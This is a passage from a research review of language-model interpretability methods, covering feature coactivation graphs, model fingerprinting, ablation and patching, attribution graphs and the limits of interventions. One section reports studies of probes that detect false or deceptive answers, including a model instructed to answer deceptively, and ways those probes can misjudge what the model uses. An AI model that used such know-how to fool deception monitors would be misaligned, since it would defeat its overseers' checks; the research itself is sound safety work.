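In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) combined correlations with more specific interventions. They gave Gemma 2 2B short prompts, such as three countries with their capitals followed by "The capital city of China is". They linked two features in adjacent layers if their activity across the prompt correlated above 0.9. They excluded the beginning-of-text token and any feature active on more than 1% of tokens in a large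 body of text. The remaining features formed small connected groups.

Some groups represented a country and others a relation, such as "capital". The team switched off the group for the country in the prompt and amplified the group for another country, then did the same with relations. With the China group off and the Nigeria group amplified, a question about China's language got the answer "English". The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer.

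| Change | Facts about countries | Translation | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country or word | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

These results are better evidence of function than a collapse in accuracy would be. Almost any damage can make a model fail, but few changes will make it answer correctly about Nigeria when asked about China. The groups were also quite specific. After the team switched off groups for countries, accuracy was still 93% on translation and 100% on verb forms.

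The correlations contributed less to this than they might seem to. Two features that are active on only one token of a short prompt correlate at exactly 1 if it is the same token, so a threshold of 0.9 mostly groups features that are active on the same word. Features in adjacent layers also correlate because the residual stream carries the same content forward, even if neither layer uses it. The group for China may be just the features that are active on the word "China".

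Whole groups outperformed single features, with success rates of 96%, 93% and 90% on the country facts, against 83%, 83% and 75% when using only the most influential feature for each country and relation. This shows that several features carry the information. To show that correlation is a good way of choosing them, the researchers would need to find that these groups beat equally large groups chosen more simply, such as the most active rare features on the same word. They also chose some of the groups by hand according to the groups' effects, a limitation they acknowledge.

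Sparse autoencoders don't fully solve the problem of choosing nodes, because the features they learn depend on which concepts occur together. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) analyses a training method that recovers all the true features only if they co-occur rarely enough. An autoencoder may fail to separate two concepts that nearly always appear together. Both would then be part of the same node, and the graph would lack what should have been one of its strongest links.

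### Communities of weight matrices

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, used the same vocabulary of communities and participation coefficients for a graph that contains no activations. Its nodes are modules, which are groups of weights such as the matrices inside an attention block. They pruned Llama 2 models separately for each of 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and recorded how much of each module survived. They also had ChatGPT list the skills that the questions required, such as planning or working memory. Two modules are strongly linked if they survive pruning for questions that need the same skills.

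Some of these links come from the arithmetic. If $b_{ik}$ is the strength of the connection between skill $i$ and module $k$, the link between two modules is

$$P_{kl}=\sum_i b_{ik}\,b_{il}$$

The formula's terms are all positive, and it doesn't subtract an average. Suppose two modules keep 90% of their weights whatever the questions, and two others always keep 30%. The link between the first two is nine times as strong as the link between the other two, although none of the four is related to a particular skill.

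The team tested the communities by fine-tuning, or training the model further on a chosen task. They trained only the modules in the community associated with certain skills, and compared this with training the same number of randomly chosen modules. Training the community gave no clear advantage in accuracy, and training all modules worked best. So the communities may describe how pruning affects the model, but they didn't identify where a skill is best trained. Bhandari and colleagues compare this to animal brains in which abilities depend on wide interaction between regions. The same result would also be expected if the communities had no functional role.

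Another alternative to correlation is to link neurons by their estimated effects on the model's output, as in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026).

The studies differ considerably in how they guard against the problems known from brain research.

| Study | Node | First token | Control for the text | Comparison for the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
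| Zheng and colleagues | Hidden dimension | Included | None reported for length or topic | Random units and the most active units |
| Liu, Gao and colleagues | One block's addition to a hidden dimension | Not stated | Four kinds of text compared | Random 15% of units, not matched in activity |
| Li and colleagues | Autoencoder feature | Not stated | None; lobes follow document type | No intervention |
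| Deng and colleagues | Autoencoder feature | Special first token left out | Same sentence with different words | The most influential single feature |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Block of weights | Not relevant | Several question sets for each skill | Random modules, same number |

Among the studies that correlate activations, only the one by Deng's team reports trying to limit the influence of signals shared across many contexts, which it did by removing frequently active features. The team also found that switching off those features makes the model's output incoherent, so the graph omits features that are important to how the model works.

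### Fingerprints and the detection of false answers

Some uses of correlation need no causal interpretation. Ordinary correlations between brain regions predict age better than partial correlations do, although they match the nerve fibres between those regions less closely. Similarly, a company checking whether a competitor copied its model needs a measurement that separates copies from independent models, whatever causes the difference.

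In brain research, Emily Finn and colleagues showed in 2015 that functional connectivity can be used to identify individuals. They analysed existing scans of 126 people, made on two days for a large brain-imaging study called the Human Connectome Project, and matched each person's correlations from one day to the most similar set from the other. With resting scans, they identified the right person more than 90% of the time. A person's anatomy, blood vessels and habits of movement also persist from day to day, so the match may not come entirely from neural activity, although this doesn't matter if the goal is only to identify people.

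Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, developed a fingerprint for language models. They ran two models on the same ten encyclopaedia texts and used ICA to find 64 networks in each model. They then averaged the activity of each network's units at every token and correlated these averages for all 4,096 pairs of networks across the two models. They averaged each pair's correlation over the ten texts and took the highest result as the score. They used rank correlation, which prevents one enormous value at the first token from determining the result.

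| Models compared | Score |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and models fine-tuned from LLaMA2 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| A model and its version with half the weights removed | 0.50 to 0.97 |
| Mistral-7B and Solar-10.7B, which was built from its weights | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and other Qwen models | 0.46 to 0.58 |
| Models trained independently | 0.17 to 0.38 |

Taking the highest of 4,096 values raises the score only slightly. For ten texts of 300 independent tokens each, chance would produce a maximum of about 0.07. Independent models scored well above that, from 0.17 to 0.38, presumably because both models in a pair were given the same text. Even so, no independent pair scored as high as a related one.

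The results are promising, but they cover only seven independent pairs. Even if those pairs were a random sample, finding no false alarms among them would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 35%. Scores around 0.55 also can't distinguish copied weights from similar training. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.54, close to the 0.57 for Mistral and Solar. Models of different sizes in one family usually share training data and a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, without being copies of each other. Before anyone used the method to accuse a developer, it would need a threshold fixed in advance and a test on many new pairs, including independent models that share a tokeniser and much of their training data.

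Zheng and colleagues used their graphs to detect false answers. They paired each of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with each of its true and false answers, which gave 5,918 texts. The models processed these texts as input and did not generate the answers themselves. A probe then classified each answer as true or false from the correlations. In three small models, the probe was up to 9.73% more accurate than several methods based on activations.

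They also compared the graphs of true and false answers to the same question. If $C_{TT}$ is the average similarity between true answers, $C_{HH}$ between false ones and $C_{TH}$ between the two kinds, their index is

$$C=C_{TT}+C_{HH}-2C_{TH}$$

It was positive for more than 80% of questions, so true and false answers tend to produce different graphs. But the answers also differ in wording. A true answer to a question that assumes a misconception often has to deny something, and may be longer. Most of the texts are probably only a few dozen tokens long, so each correlation is noisy and sensitive to length.

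The split between training and test data could also have made the task easier. Each question has about seven answers. The researchers used 80% of the data for training but don't say whether they kept all answers to a question on the same side of the split. If they divided the answers at random, nearly every test answer belonged to a question that also appeared in the training data, often with a similar answer. The probe could then succeed partly by memorizing the topic and the correct view of it.

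A detector meant only to predict doesn't need an explanation of why its correlations differ, but it does have to work on the cases where people would use it. These include new questions on subjects absent from training, true and false answers of similar length and style, and answers the model wrote itself. The detector also has to be useful at the proportion of false answers found in practice. If it correctly classifies 80% of true answers and 80% of false ones, and 5% of a model's answers are false, only about 17% of the answers it flags as false will actually be false.

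## Intervention experiments on language models

A reliable correlation is enough to detect a language model's false answers, but repairing the model requires knowing what produces them. Doctors face the same problem. If a brain region is unusually active in people with depression, it may cause the symptoms, compensate for them or merely accompany them, so treating the region could help, harm or do nothing. The effects of strokes and surgical lesions have been a better guide, helping doctors choose where to apply magnetic pulses for depression and where to implant electrodes for Parkinson's disease.

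### Changing a brain and changing a model

To show that a change caused an outcome, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without it. Brain researchers can't observe a stroke patient on the same day without the stroke, so they compare patients with one another, or real stimulation with a sham version. With a language model, a researcher can run the same text twice and change one unit in the second run. The two runs otherwise differ only by rounding, so any larger difference in the output comes from the change.

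| Intervention | What it changes | Reversible | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke or injury | Whatever tissue it destroys | Rarely | What the patient was like before, and effects on distant regions |
| Magnetic stimulation | A patch of cortex under the coil | Usually | Whether it excites or inhibits |
| Implanted electrodes | Tissue around each contact | Yes | Which nearby cells and fibres respond |
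| Optogenetics, mostly in animals | Neurons that genetic engineering has made sensitive to light | Yes | Whether the forced activity resembles natural activity |
| Ablation or patching in a model | Chosen units, set to exact values | Yes, completely | Whether the new values resemble any that the model normally produces |

Even the direction of a brain intervention's effect can be unclear. Researchers generally expect rapid magnetic pulses to make the cortex more excitable, but in up to 30% of people the pulses have no effect or the opposite one. In a model, the researcher sets the new value directly.

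Brain researchers often combine interventions with correlations. Lesions that cause the same symptom may not overlap, so researchers look up each damaged site in a map of functional connectivity from healthy people and check whether the sites all correlate with a common region. If they do, the evidence implicates the network of damaged sites, but not the common region, which may be intact in every patient. Testing that region requires a separate intervention. For example, lesions that impair face recognition tend to have functional connections to an area at the back of the right fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain. Electrical stimulation confirmed that this area is involved, because stimulating it distorts how people see faces, while stimulating the same area on the left, or the front of the right fusiform gyrus, does not.

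Researchers with access to a model's weights can also compute gradients, which have no counterpart in brain research. A gradient is the rate at which an output would change if a unit's activity changed slightly. One backward pass through the network computes it for every unit. Ablating neurons one at a time would instead take a separate run for each, and Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 458,752 MLP neurons to test on every text. If a neuron's activity is 2 and the gradient of the log probability of the next word is 0.3, setting the neuron to zero should lower the log probability by about 0.6, which cuts the probability itself to 55% of what it was. This is an estimate, because the gradient may change as the activity falls to zero.

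### From a graph to a causal test

Igor Shilov and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used gradients to build a graph and then tested its communities by intervention. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, they applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B with ten million prompts, mostly educational web pages, encyclopaedia articles and mathematics. They scored each MLP neuron at the last token of each prompt:

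$$\text{score}_j=|h_j\,g_j|,\qquad g_j=\frac{\partial \ln p(\hat y)}{\partial h_j}$$

Here $h_j$ is the activity of neuron $j$, $\hat y$ is the model's most probable next token, and $g_j$ is the gradient of that token's log probability. The score estimates how large an effect setting the neuron to zero would have. The team kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 per prompt. As a check, they compared the scores with earlier work that identified 28 neurons for addition in one layer. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 17 of the 28. For questions about weekdays, they included 14 of the 15 known neurons.

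The team then counted how often each pair of neurons made the list for the same prompt. A raw count would mostly link neurons that make the list often, much as degree in a brain graph favours regions in large communities. They therefore used a z-score, which measures how far the count exceeds what the two neurons' individual frequencies predict. In its simplest form,

$$z_{ij}\approx\frac{n_{ij}-E_{ij}}{\sqrt{E_{ij}}},\qquad E_{ij}=\frac{n_i n_j}{N}$$

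where $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of prompts for each neuron, $n_{ij}$ the number they share, and $N$ the total. Two neurons that each make the list for a million of the ten million prompts should share 100,000 by chance. If they share 101,000, $z$ is only 3.2. Two neurons with 1,000 prompts each should share 0.1, so sharing just five gives a $z$ of 15.5. The team required at least five shared prompts and a $z$ of at least 8, so only the second pair would get a link.

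The z-score doesn't correct for subject matter, so two neurons that matter only in computer code can get a link even if their functions are unrelated. A link is therefore only a reason to test the pair.

To find communities, the team used the Leiden algorithm with an objective that rewards strong links inside a group and charges for each pair of members:

$$\sum_c\left(e_c-\gamma\,\frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{2}\right)$$

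Here $e_c$ is the total weight of the links inside community $c$, $n_c$ is its number of neurons, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the penalty. Three neurons joined by three links of weight 100 each score 300 − 192 = 108 when $\gamma$ is 64, so they stay together. When $\gamma$ is 128, they score −84, so it is better to split them up. Brain researchers often have to choose one setting and defend it. Shilov's team used six, pooled the results, and then used causal tests to separate good groups from bad ones. They kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

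They also set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which appeared on the list for more than 20% of prompts. These neurons are not in any community, but the team left them on during the tests that switch off most of a layer. Deng's team likewise left very common features out of its graph.

Each test compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after an intervention, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

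$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_w p(w)\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

where $p$ is the original distribution and $q$ the new one. It is zero if nothing changes. If only two words are possible and the likelier one falls from 90% to 62%, the divergence is about 0.2. If it falls to 33%, the divergence is about 0.7. The team used these two values as thresholds.

| Test | MLP neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | Required divergence |
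|---|---|---|
| Is the community necessary? | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Is the community sufficient? | All except the community and always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Do the layers matter? | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

Without the last test, a community could appear sufficient in layers that contribute nothing to the prediction, because any group of neurons would appear sufficient there. A community explains a prompt if it passes all three tests in the same set of layers.

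### Six neurons for "an"

One community of six neurons promotes words that start with a vowel when the preceding word is "an". The neurons are each in a different layer, between layers 2 and 14. The team tested the community on 8,000 prompts that end in "an", chosen without regard to whether the community affected them.

Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. If the model had put all its probability on vowel-initial words before the removal, that divergence would mean their total probability had fallen to about 0.7%. On the prompt "Diagnostic services play an", the model's first choice changed from "essential" to "crucial". Removing six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts.

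The team then switched off all 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers except the six neurons and four always-on neurons. The median divergence was only 0.053, so setting about 86,000 neurons to zero hardly changed the predictions. The damage from removing the six is therefore unlikely to come merely from zero being an unusual value.

Removing every MLP neuron in the six layers except the always-on ones gave a median of 3.15, less than removing the six neurons alone. The other neurons probably push towards different words, and that push has more effect when nothing opposes it. In all these tests, the team intervened only at the last token and left attention and the other 26 layers working normally. The six neurons therefore account for what the feed-forward blocks of six layers contribute at that position, not for everything the model knows about "a" and "an".

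The community was also specific, since 99.7% of the 20,339 held-out prompts on which it passed the tests ended in the article "an". This is much stronger evidence of a function than a large drop in accuracy after zeroing hubs, because the intervention shows when the neurons matter and which words they promote.

### How much of the model the communities explain

Across nearly nine million held-out prompts, the communities explained the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3% of prompts. Single communities explained at least four layers for 8.7% and at least twelve for 3.3%. Communities of 16 or fewer neurons were enough for 6.7%.

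Testing thousands of communities in many combinations of layers will produce some successes by chance. To measure how many, the team shuffled neurons between communities, keeping each neuron in its layer and each community at its original size. The shuffled communities explained about 3% of prompts. The team made this comparison in a smaller experiment with a million prompts, where it also tried other ways of scoring neurons.

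| Score for choosing neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activity multiplied by gradient | 9.94% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |
| Activity alone | 2.72% |
| Activity relative to the neuron's usual level | 2.53% |

Scores based only on activity did no better than the shuffled communities. That baseline is demanding because its neurons come from communities that the gradient method found, so they already tend to matter. Still, with the same graph method and tests, scores based only on activity were much less useful than scores that also included how sensitive the prediction was to each neuron. This is direct evidence that recorded activity can be a poor guide to which neurons work together, at least for graphs built from each prompt's most active neurons. The experiment didn't test graphs of ordinary correlations.

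The method leaves about nine prompts in ten unexplained. Shilov and colleagues note that those prompts may still have small groups of responsible neurons. The data may contain too few examples of a behaviour, the gradient score may miss its neurons, or the algorithm may split them up. At any one setting, the algorithm puts each neuron in only one community, although a neuron could take part in several mechanisms. Looking only at the last token also misses mechanisms spread over several positions. In "2+5=", for example, some neurons may process the numbers before the model reaches the equals sign.

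The functions of the communities are less certain than their effects. A language model sorted 5,281 of them into categories. It classed 42% as completing common phrases such as "each other" and only 4% as retrieving information or computing something, but the team warns that these labels may be wrong or too broad. The method also finds frequent behaviours more easily, so these proportions may be a poor guide to the studied model as a whole.

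### Groups that matter when no member does

Shilov's team also tested all 64 combinations of the six "an" neurons on 100 prompts where the community had passed. They kept the other MLP neurons in those layers switched off, except the always-on ones.

| Neurons kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
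| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Of the six neurons, the one in layer 14 has the largest effect on its own, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. A researcher who ablated the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, even though the group is necessary. The team calls this "redundant voting", with votes of unequal weight.

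Simple addition can produce this pattern. Suppose the log odds of a vowel-initial word start at −4 and each of six neurons adds 2. With all six, the log odds are 8 and the probability is 99.97%. With five it is still 99.75%, and with none it is 1.8%. Nothing else in the network has to compensate for the missing neuron, because the other five are enough to keep the probability near 100%. Gradients can also fail to reveal such neurons, because a small change in any one of them hardly affects a probability that high.

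Redundancy isn't universal. In a seven-neuron community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. But where redundancy exists, only joint ablations can reveal it. The neurons in the first 30 layers form about $10^{31}$ possible groups of six, too many to test, so researchers need something like a graph to choose candidates. Redundancy also affects how to interpret single lesions in other systems, since some of the transistors that Jonas and Kording disabled without effect may matter in combination.

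### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use, because the residual stream carries forward whatever earlier layers wrote. Some of this is information that later layers never access, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover." Suppose a layer's output contains two numbers, $u$ and $v$, and every later layer reads only $u$. A probe can recover $v$ perfectly even though changing $v$ has no effect on the model's output.

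*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found two kinds of mismatch between probe results and intervention effects in models that handle both text and images. In Chameleon-7B, probes could distinguish spatial problems from logical ones at every layer, but interventions took effect at a particular early layer. In part of another model, BAGEL, probes could read the information only in certain layers, and changing the activations along a single direction had no effect. In either model, the layers where probes succeeded would have been a poor guide to where to intervene.

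The difference matters for probes meant to detect lies. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model. They gave the model factual statements and told it to answer deceptively. They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations at layer 20 into 16,384 features. One ranking ordered the features by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and another by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. The top 200 features in each ranking shared only 22, although chance would give about 2.

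Switching off 16 features from the top of both rankings changed the model's answer on 13% of statements. The figure was 6% for 16 features that ranked high only for the probe, and 1% for 16 random features. When the team chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12% versus 9%, while random features stayed at 1%.

So the features that ranked high only for the probe had less influence, but still some. Part of the gap arises because the ranking ignores how active each feature is. A feature can point in exactly the probe's direction but never be active on these statements, so switching it off does nothing. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by their actual contribution to the probe's output, switching them off changed 18% of the answers, more than switching off the features at the top of both rankings. The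 experiment is therefore better evidence against judging a probe by its weights than against the probe itself. Switching features off also didn't make the model honest. Of 90 changed answers in one test, 86 went from "True" to "False", whatever the correct answer was.

Activation patching gave a sharper contrast in *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), which tested models on completing rhyming couplets. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the final word of the second line from activations at the line break, on average eight tokens earlier. In the largest models of three families, the probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first word after it. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did,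 but replacing the activations at the last word of the first line worked at every layer.

The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, so it is uncertain (48% to 78%), but the difference between the models is much larger than that uncertainty. Qwen and Llama clearly follow the rhyme word when it conflicts with the line break, but they could still use the information at the line break as a backup, like one of the redundant "an" neurons. Testing this would require removing the rhyme from the earlier word as well.

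Models can also use information that probes decode poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained image models to count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of the object tokens strongly affected the model's count, although linear probes decoded the count poorly from those activations. In the final layer, probes decoded it well, but replacing the activations had no effect. One likely reason is that such models usually take their answer from a separate summary token, so little or no computation after that point uses the object tokens.

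### When "unused" is the wrong conclusion

In many of these studies, researchers ablate the direction a probe found and, if the model's behaviour stays the same, conclude that the model doesn't need the information. For example, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes a probe that distinguished true from false premises in Minerva-7B with 77% accuracy. Removing what the probe used changed the model's output in only 3 cases, no more than a control did. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) similarly found relations that were readable in Qwen3 14B but whose directions only weakly influenced its predictions.

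Jiang (2026) objects in *Refit the Probe* that removing one direction usually leaves the information in place. Suppose a layer stores the same value $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. If the model also reads the second copy, its behaviour doesn't change, even though that behaviour depends entirely on $y$.

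This happened in every network Jiang checked, mostly small ones trained to track a running state, such as how many brackets are open. In one, a probe's accuracy was 0.987 before the ablation and 0.988 after refitting. Jiang then removed direction after direction until no linear probe did better than chance. Deleting all of these directions reduced two pretrained models' accuracy on the task by 71% and 89%, which showed that the models needed information that had looked unused. Deleting equally many random directions reduced accuracy by less than 3%.

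Removing every trace of a variable can require deleting many directions, up to 256 of 768 in the smaller pretrained models, and some of these may also carry other information that the task needs. Deleting random directions only partly controls for this, because they may carry less of the network's activity. A linear method also can't guarantee that all information about the variable is gone, since the network may store some of it nonlinearly.

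Results for larger models support Jiang's warning. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed directions that represent which language a text is in. A probe trained before the removal often failed afterwards, but a retrained probe still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. The null result for Minerva-7B therefore doesn't show that the model ignores whether a premise is true. This objection applies less to the rhyme experiment, because patching replaced everything at that position and layer rather than a single direction.

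Researchers have known since at least 2021 that a model may not use information that can be read from its activations. *Before the Choice* (2026) credits Ravichander and colleagues with showing that probes can succeed on properties a model doesn't need for its task. It credits Elazar and colleagues with testing whether a model uses information by removing it and observing the model's behaviour. Jiang removes information with the same method as Elazar's team, and adds a simple check that the removal succeeded.

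### Tracing influence through the weights

Another approach is to build an attribution graph, which shows how the active features in a model influenced one another and the output on a particular prompt. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the version that most later work follows. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates a model's feed-forward blocks using sparse features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of the feed-forward blocks in that layer and all later ones.

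The substitute isn't exact. With the transcoder in place of its feed-forward blocks, a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only about half of a set of test prompts. For each prompt under study, the team therefore adds correction terms, called error nodes, that make up the difference. They also freeze the attention patterns and the scaling in the normalisation at their values on that prompt. The influence of one feature on another's input is then linear, and the strength of a link is

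$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source feature and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the direct paths through the weights from source to target. The links into a feature sum to its input. If one source has activity 4 and weight 0.5, and another has activity 3 and weight −0.2, they contribute 2 and −0.6. An inactive source contributes nothing. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same approach, describes a link as the source's effect "unmediated by other nodes". A correlation graph has neither this direction nor this separation of direct effects from indirect ones.

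But the links describe the substitute network, so researchers have to check them in the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. On the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a path from features for Dallas through features for Texas to "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but not those for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

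They also found features for possible rhyme words at the line break of a couplet. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature and adding the "green" feature there changed the last word of the next line, while the same intervention at other tokens had no effect. Ma and Rui later found something similar in Gemma-3-27B but not in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, so a mechanism confirmed in one model may be absent from another.

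Some agreement between a graph and an intervention is automatic, because the researchers hold the activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and give most weight to effects on the model's output. In a more systematic test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features and measured how other features responded. The rank correlation between predicted and observed effects was 0.72. The substitute and original networks responded similarly one layer after a change, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, so long chains in a graph deserve less trust than short ones.

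Freezing attention leaves out part of the explanation. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, a graph can show that the earlier "Sally" led the model to predict "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. On other prompts, error nodes hide the important steps. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Several other laboratories have reproduced the method on open models. In a joint report with them, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues compare the graphs to "execution traces". A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but not how it adds numbers in general.

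The weights might seem to offer the general account, because they are the same for every prompt. But millions of features share the residual stream, and two that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. Ameisen's team calls this interference. To filter it out, they multiply the direct weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by a measure of how active the two are together:

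$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}}=\frac{E[a_i a_j]}{E[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

The averages run over a large set of texts. A weight of 0.8 between features that never occur together becomes zero, while a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.5 if the source feature's activity averages 5 when the target feature is active. The filtered connections are much easier to interpret, but like correlations, they depend on which texts the researcher chose. They also miss some of the strongest influences. If one feature always silences another, the two are never active together, and the filter sets the connection between them to zero.

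## Experiments and proofs on the limits of intervention

Interventions can correct conclusions drawn from recordings, but they can also lead to false conclusions. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on a neuroscience news site, argues that AI researchers who intervene on models face the same problems as brain researchers. The essay treats a causal explanation as a prediction that still holds after someone changes the system. For example, the drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and can cause headaches, so a headache might predict relief, but a painkiller that removes the headache should leave the relief unchanged. Finding out which predictions hold requires measuring and changing a system's parts, and the essay lists evidence that even this may not explain a complex network.

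The essay's claim that fully understanding a circuit can take exponentially many interventions matches Venkatakrishnan Ramaswamy's 2019 analysis of abstract brain networks. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proved related limits for artificial networks, including limits on approximate answers. The essay also warns that an intervention can tie a function to the wrong part of a network, a problem that *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) described. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) showed that editing weights outside the place where a fact seems to be stored can change a model's answer. The essay's warning that a simplified description can fail on new kinds of data matches 2024 work by Dan Friedman and colleagues. Its remark that neuroscience's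 tools failed on modest circuitry nearly a decade ago fits Jonas and Kording's study of a microprocessor.

The circuit hypothesis holds that specific subnetworks produce specific behaviours. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested six published circuits on how well they preserve the model's behaviour, how localised that behaviour is and whether the circuits contain unnecessary parts. Circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand met these criteria, while those discovered in transformers met them to varying degrees.

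### Ablations that create unnatural states

Ablating a unit by setting it to zero may put the model in a state it never reaches on its own. Setting the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to their averages did much less harm than setting them to zero, but an average can be just as unnatural as zero.

Suppose a unit A is always 1 or −1, equally often, and a feed-forward block computes

$$d=\max(0,A+1)-2\max(0,A)+\max(0,A-1)$$

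Let $d$ be 0 at both of A's usual values and 1 when A is zero. Let the output be $C-10d$, where C is some other signal. On every real text the output is C, whichever usual value A takes.

| Replacement for A | d | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Its value on another text (1 or −1) | 0 | C |
| Zero | 1 | C − 10 |
| Its average over many texts (also zero) | 1 | C − 10 |

Two of the three methods make an irrelevant unit look essential. Activation patching avoids this mistake because it uses only values that occur. It can still create combinations of values that don't occur. For example, if A and B are equal on every text, replacing only A can make them differ.

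Adolfi and colleagues accept the criticism of zero-ablation but note that the method may be justified in some cases, such as when researchers prune a network to find a small part that works alone. An unnatural state is unlikely to preserve a behaviour by accident, so zero-ablation can be good evidence that the remaining units are sufficient for the behaviour, even if it is weak evidence that the removed units are necessary.

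### Layers that compensate

An ablation can also make an important unit look irrelevant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from language models during factual recall and found that another layer compensated. Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units, would be an obvious explanation, but the effect also appeared in models trained without it. An ablation usually affected only a few later layers, which makes the compensation easier to locate.

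Compensation and redundancy can produce the same results in simple ablation tests. Consider two small networks, each with two units:

- Redundant: $A=1$, $B=1$, output $=\min(1,A+B)$
- Backup: $A=1$, $B=\max(0,1-A)$, output $=A+B$

| Intervention | Redundant network | Backup network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to zero | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to zero | 1 | 1 |
| Set both to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to zero, hold B at its original value | 1 | 0 |

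Either unit alone can produce the output, so only ablating both has an effect. In the redundant network, both units are active before any ablation, as are the neurons for "an" in Llama-3.1-8B. In the backup network, B is inactive until A is ablated. Holding B at its original value while ablating A distinguishes the two networks, because it measures A's effect without B's response. However, this leaves both units at zero in the backup network, a state that network never enters by itself.

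Some compensation needs no dedicated backup. McGrath and colleagues found that late feed-forward blocks tend to lower the score of the model's most likely next token. If such a block removes half of what earlier layers add to a token's score, deleting an earlier contribution of 2 lowers the final score by only 1.

Normalisation has a similar effect. Suppose the components that favour an answer contribute 4 in total to a residual stream vector of length 10, so that the answer's normalised score is 4/10 = 0.40. Removing a component that contributes 1 would lower the score to 0.30 if the vector's length stayed the same. If the length also falls to 9, the score is 3/9 ≈ 0.33, so the drop is a third smaller even though no later layer has changed what it adds.

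Later research has continued to study such corrections, including *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026).

### Patches that open a dormant pathway

Researchers often suspect that a model stores information in a combination of units, so they patch activity along one direction instead of replacing whole units. If $h$ is a component's activity on one text, $h'$ its activity on another and $v$ a direction of length 1, the patched activity is

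$$h_{\text{patched}}=h+(v\cdot h'-v\cdot h)\,v$$

Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can change the output in exactly the intended way without revealing how the model normally works. Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units have the values $(x,0,x)$, and the output is

$$y=2h_2+h_3=x$$

The third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first also contains $x$ but isn't connected to the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always zero but would affect the output if it weren't.

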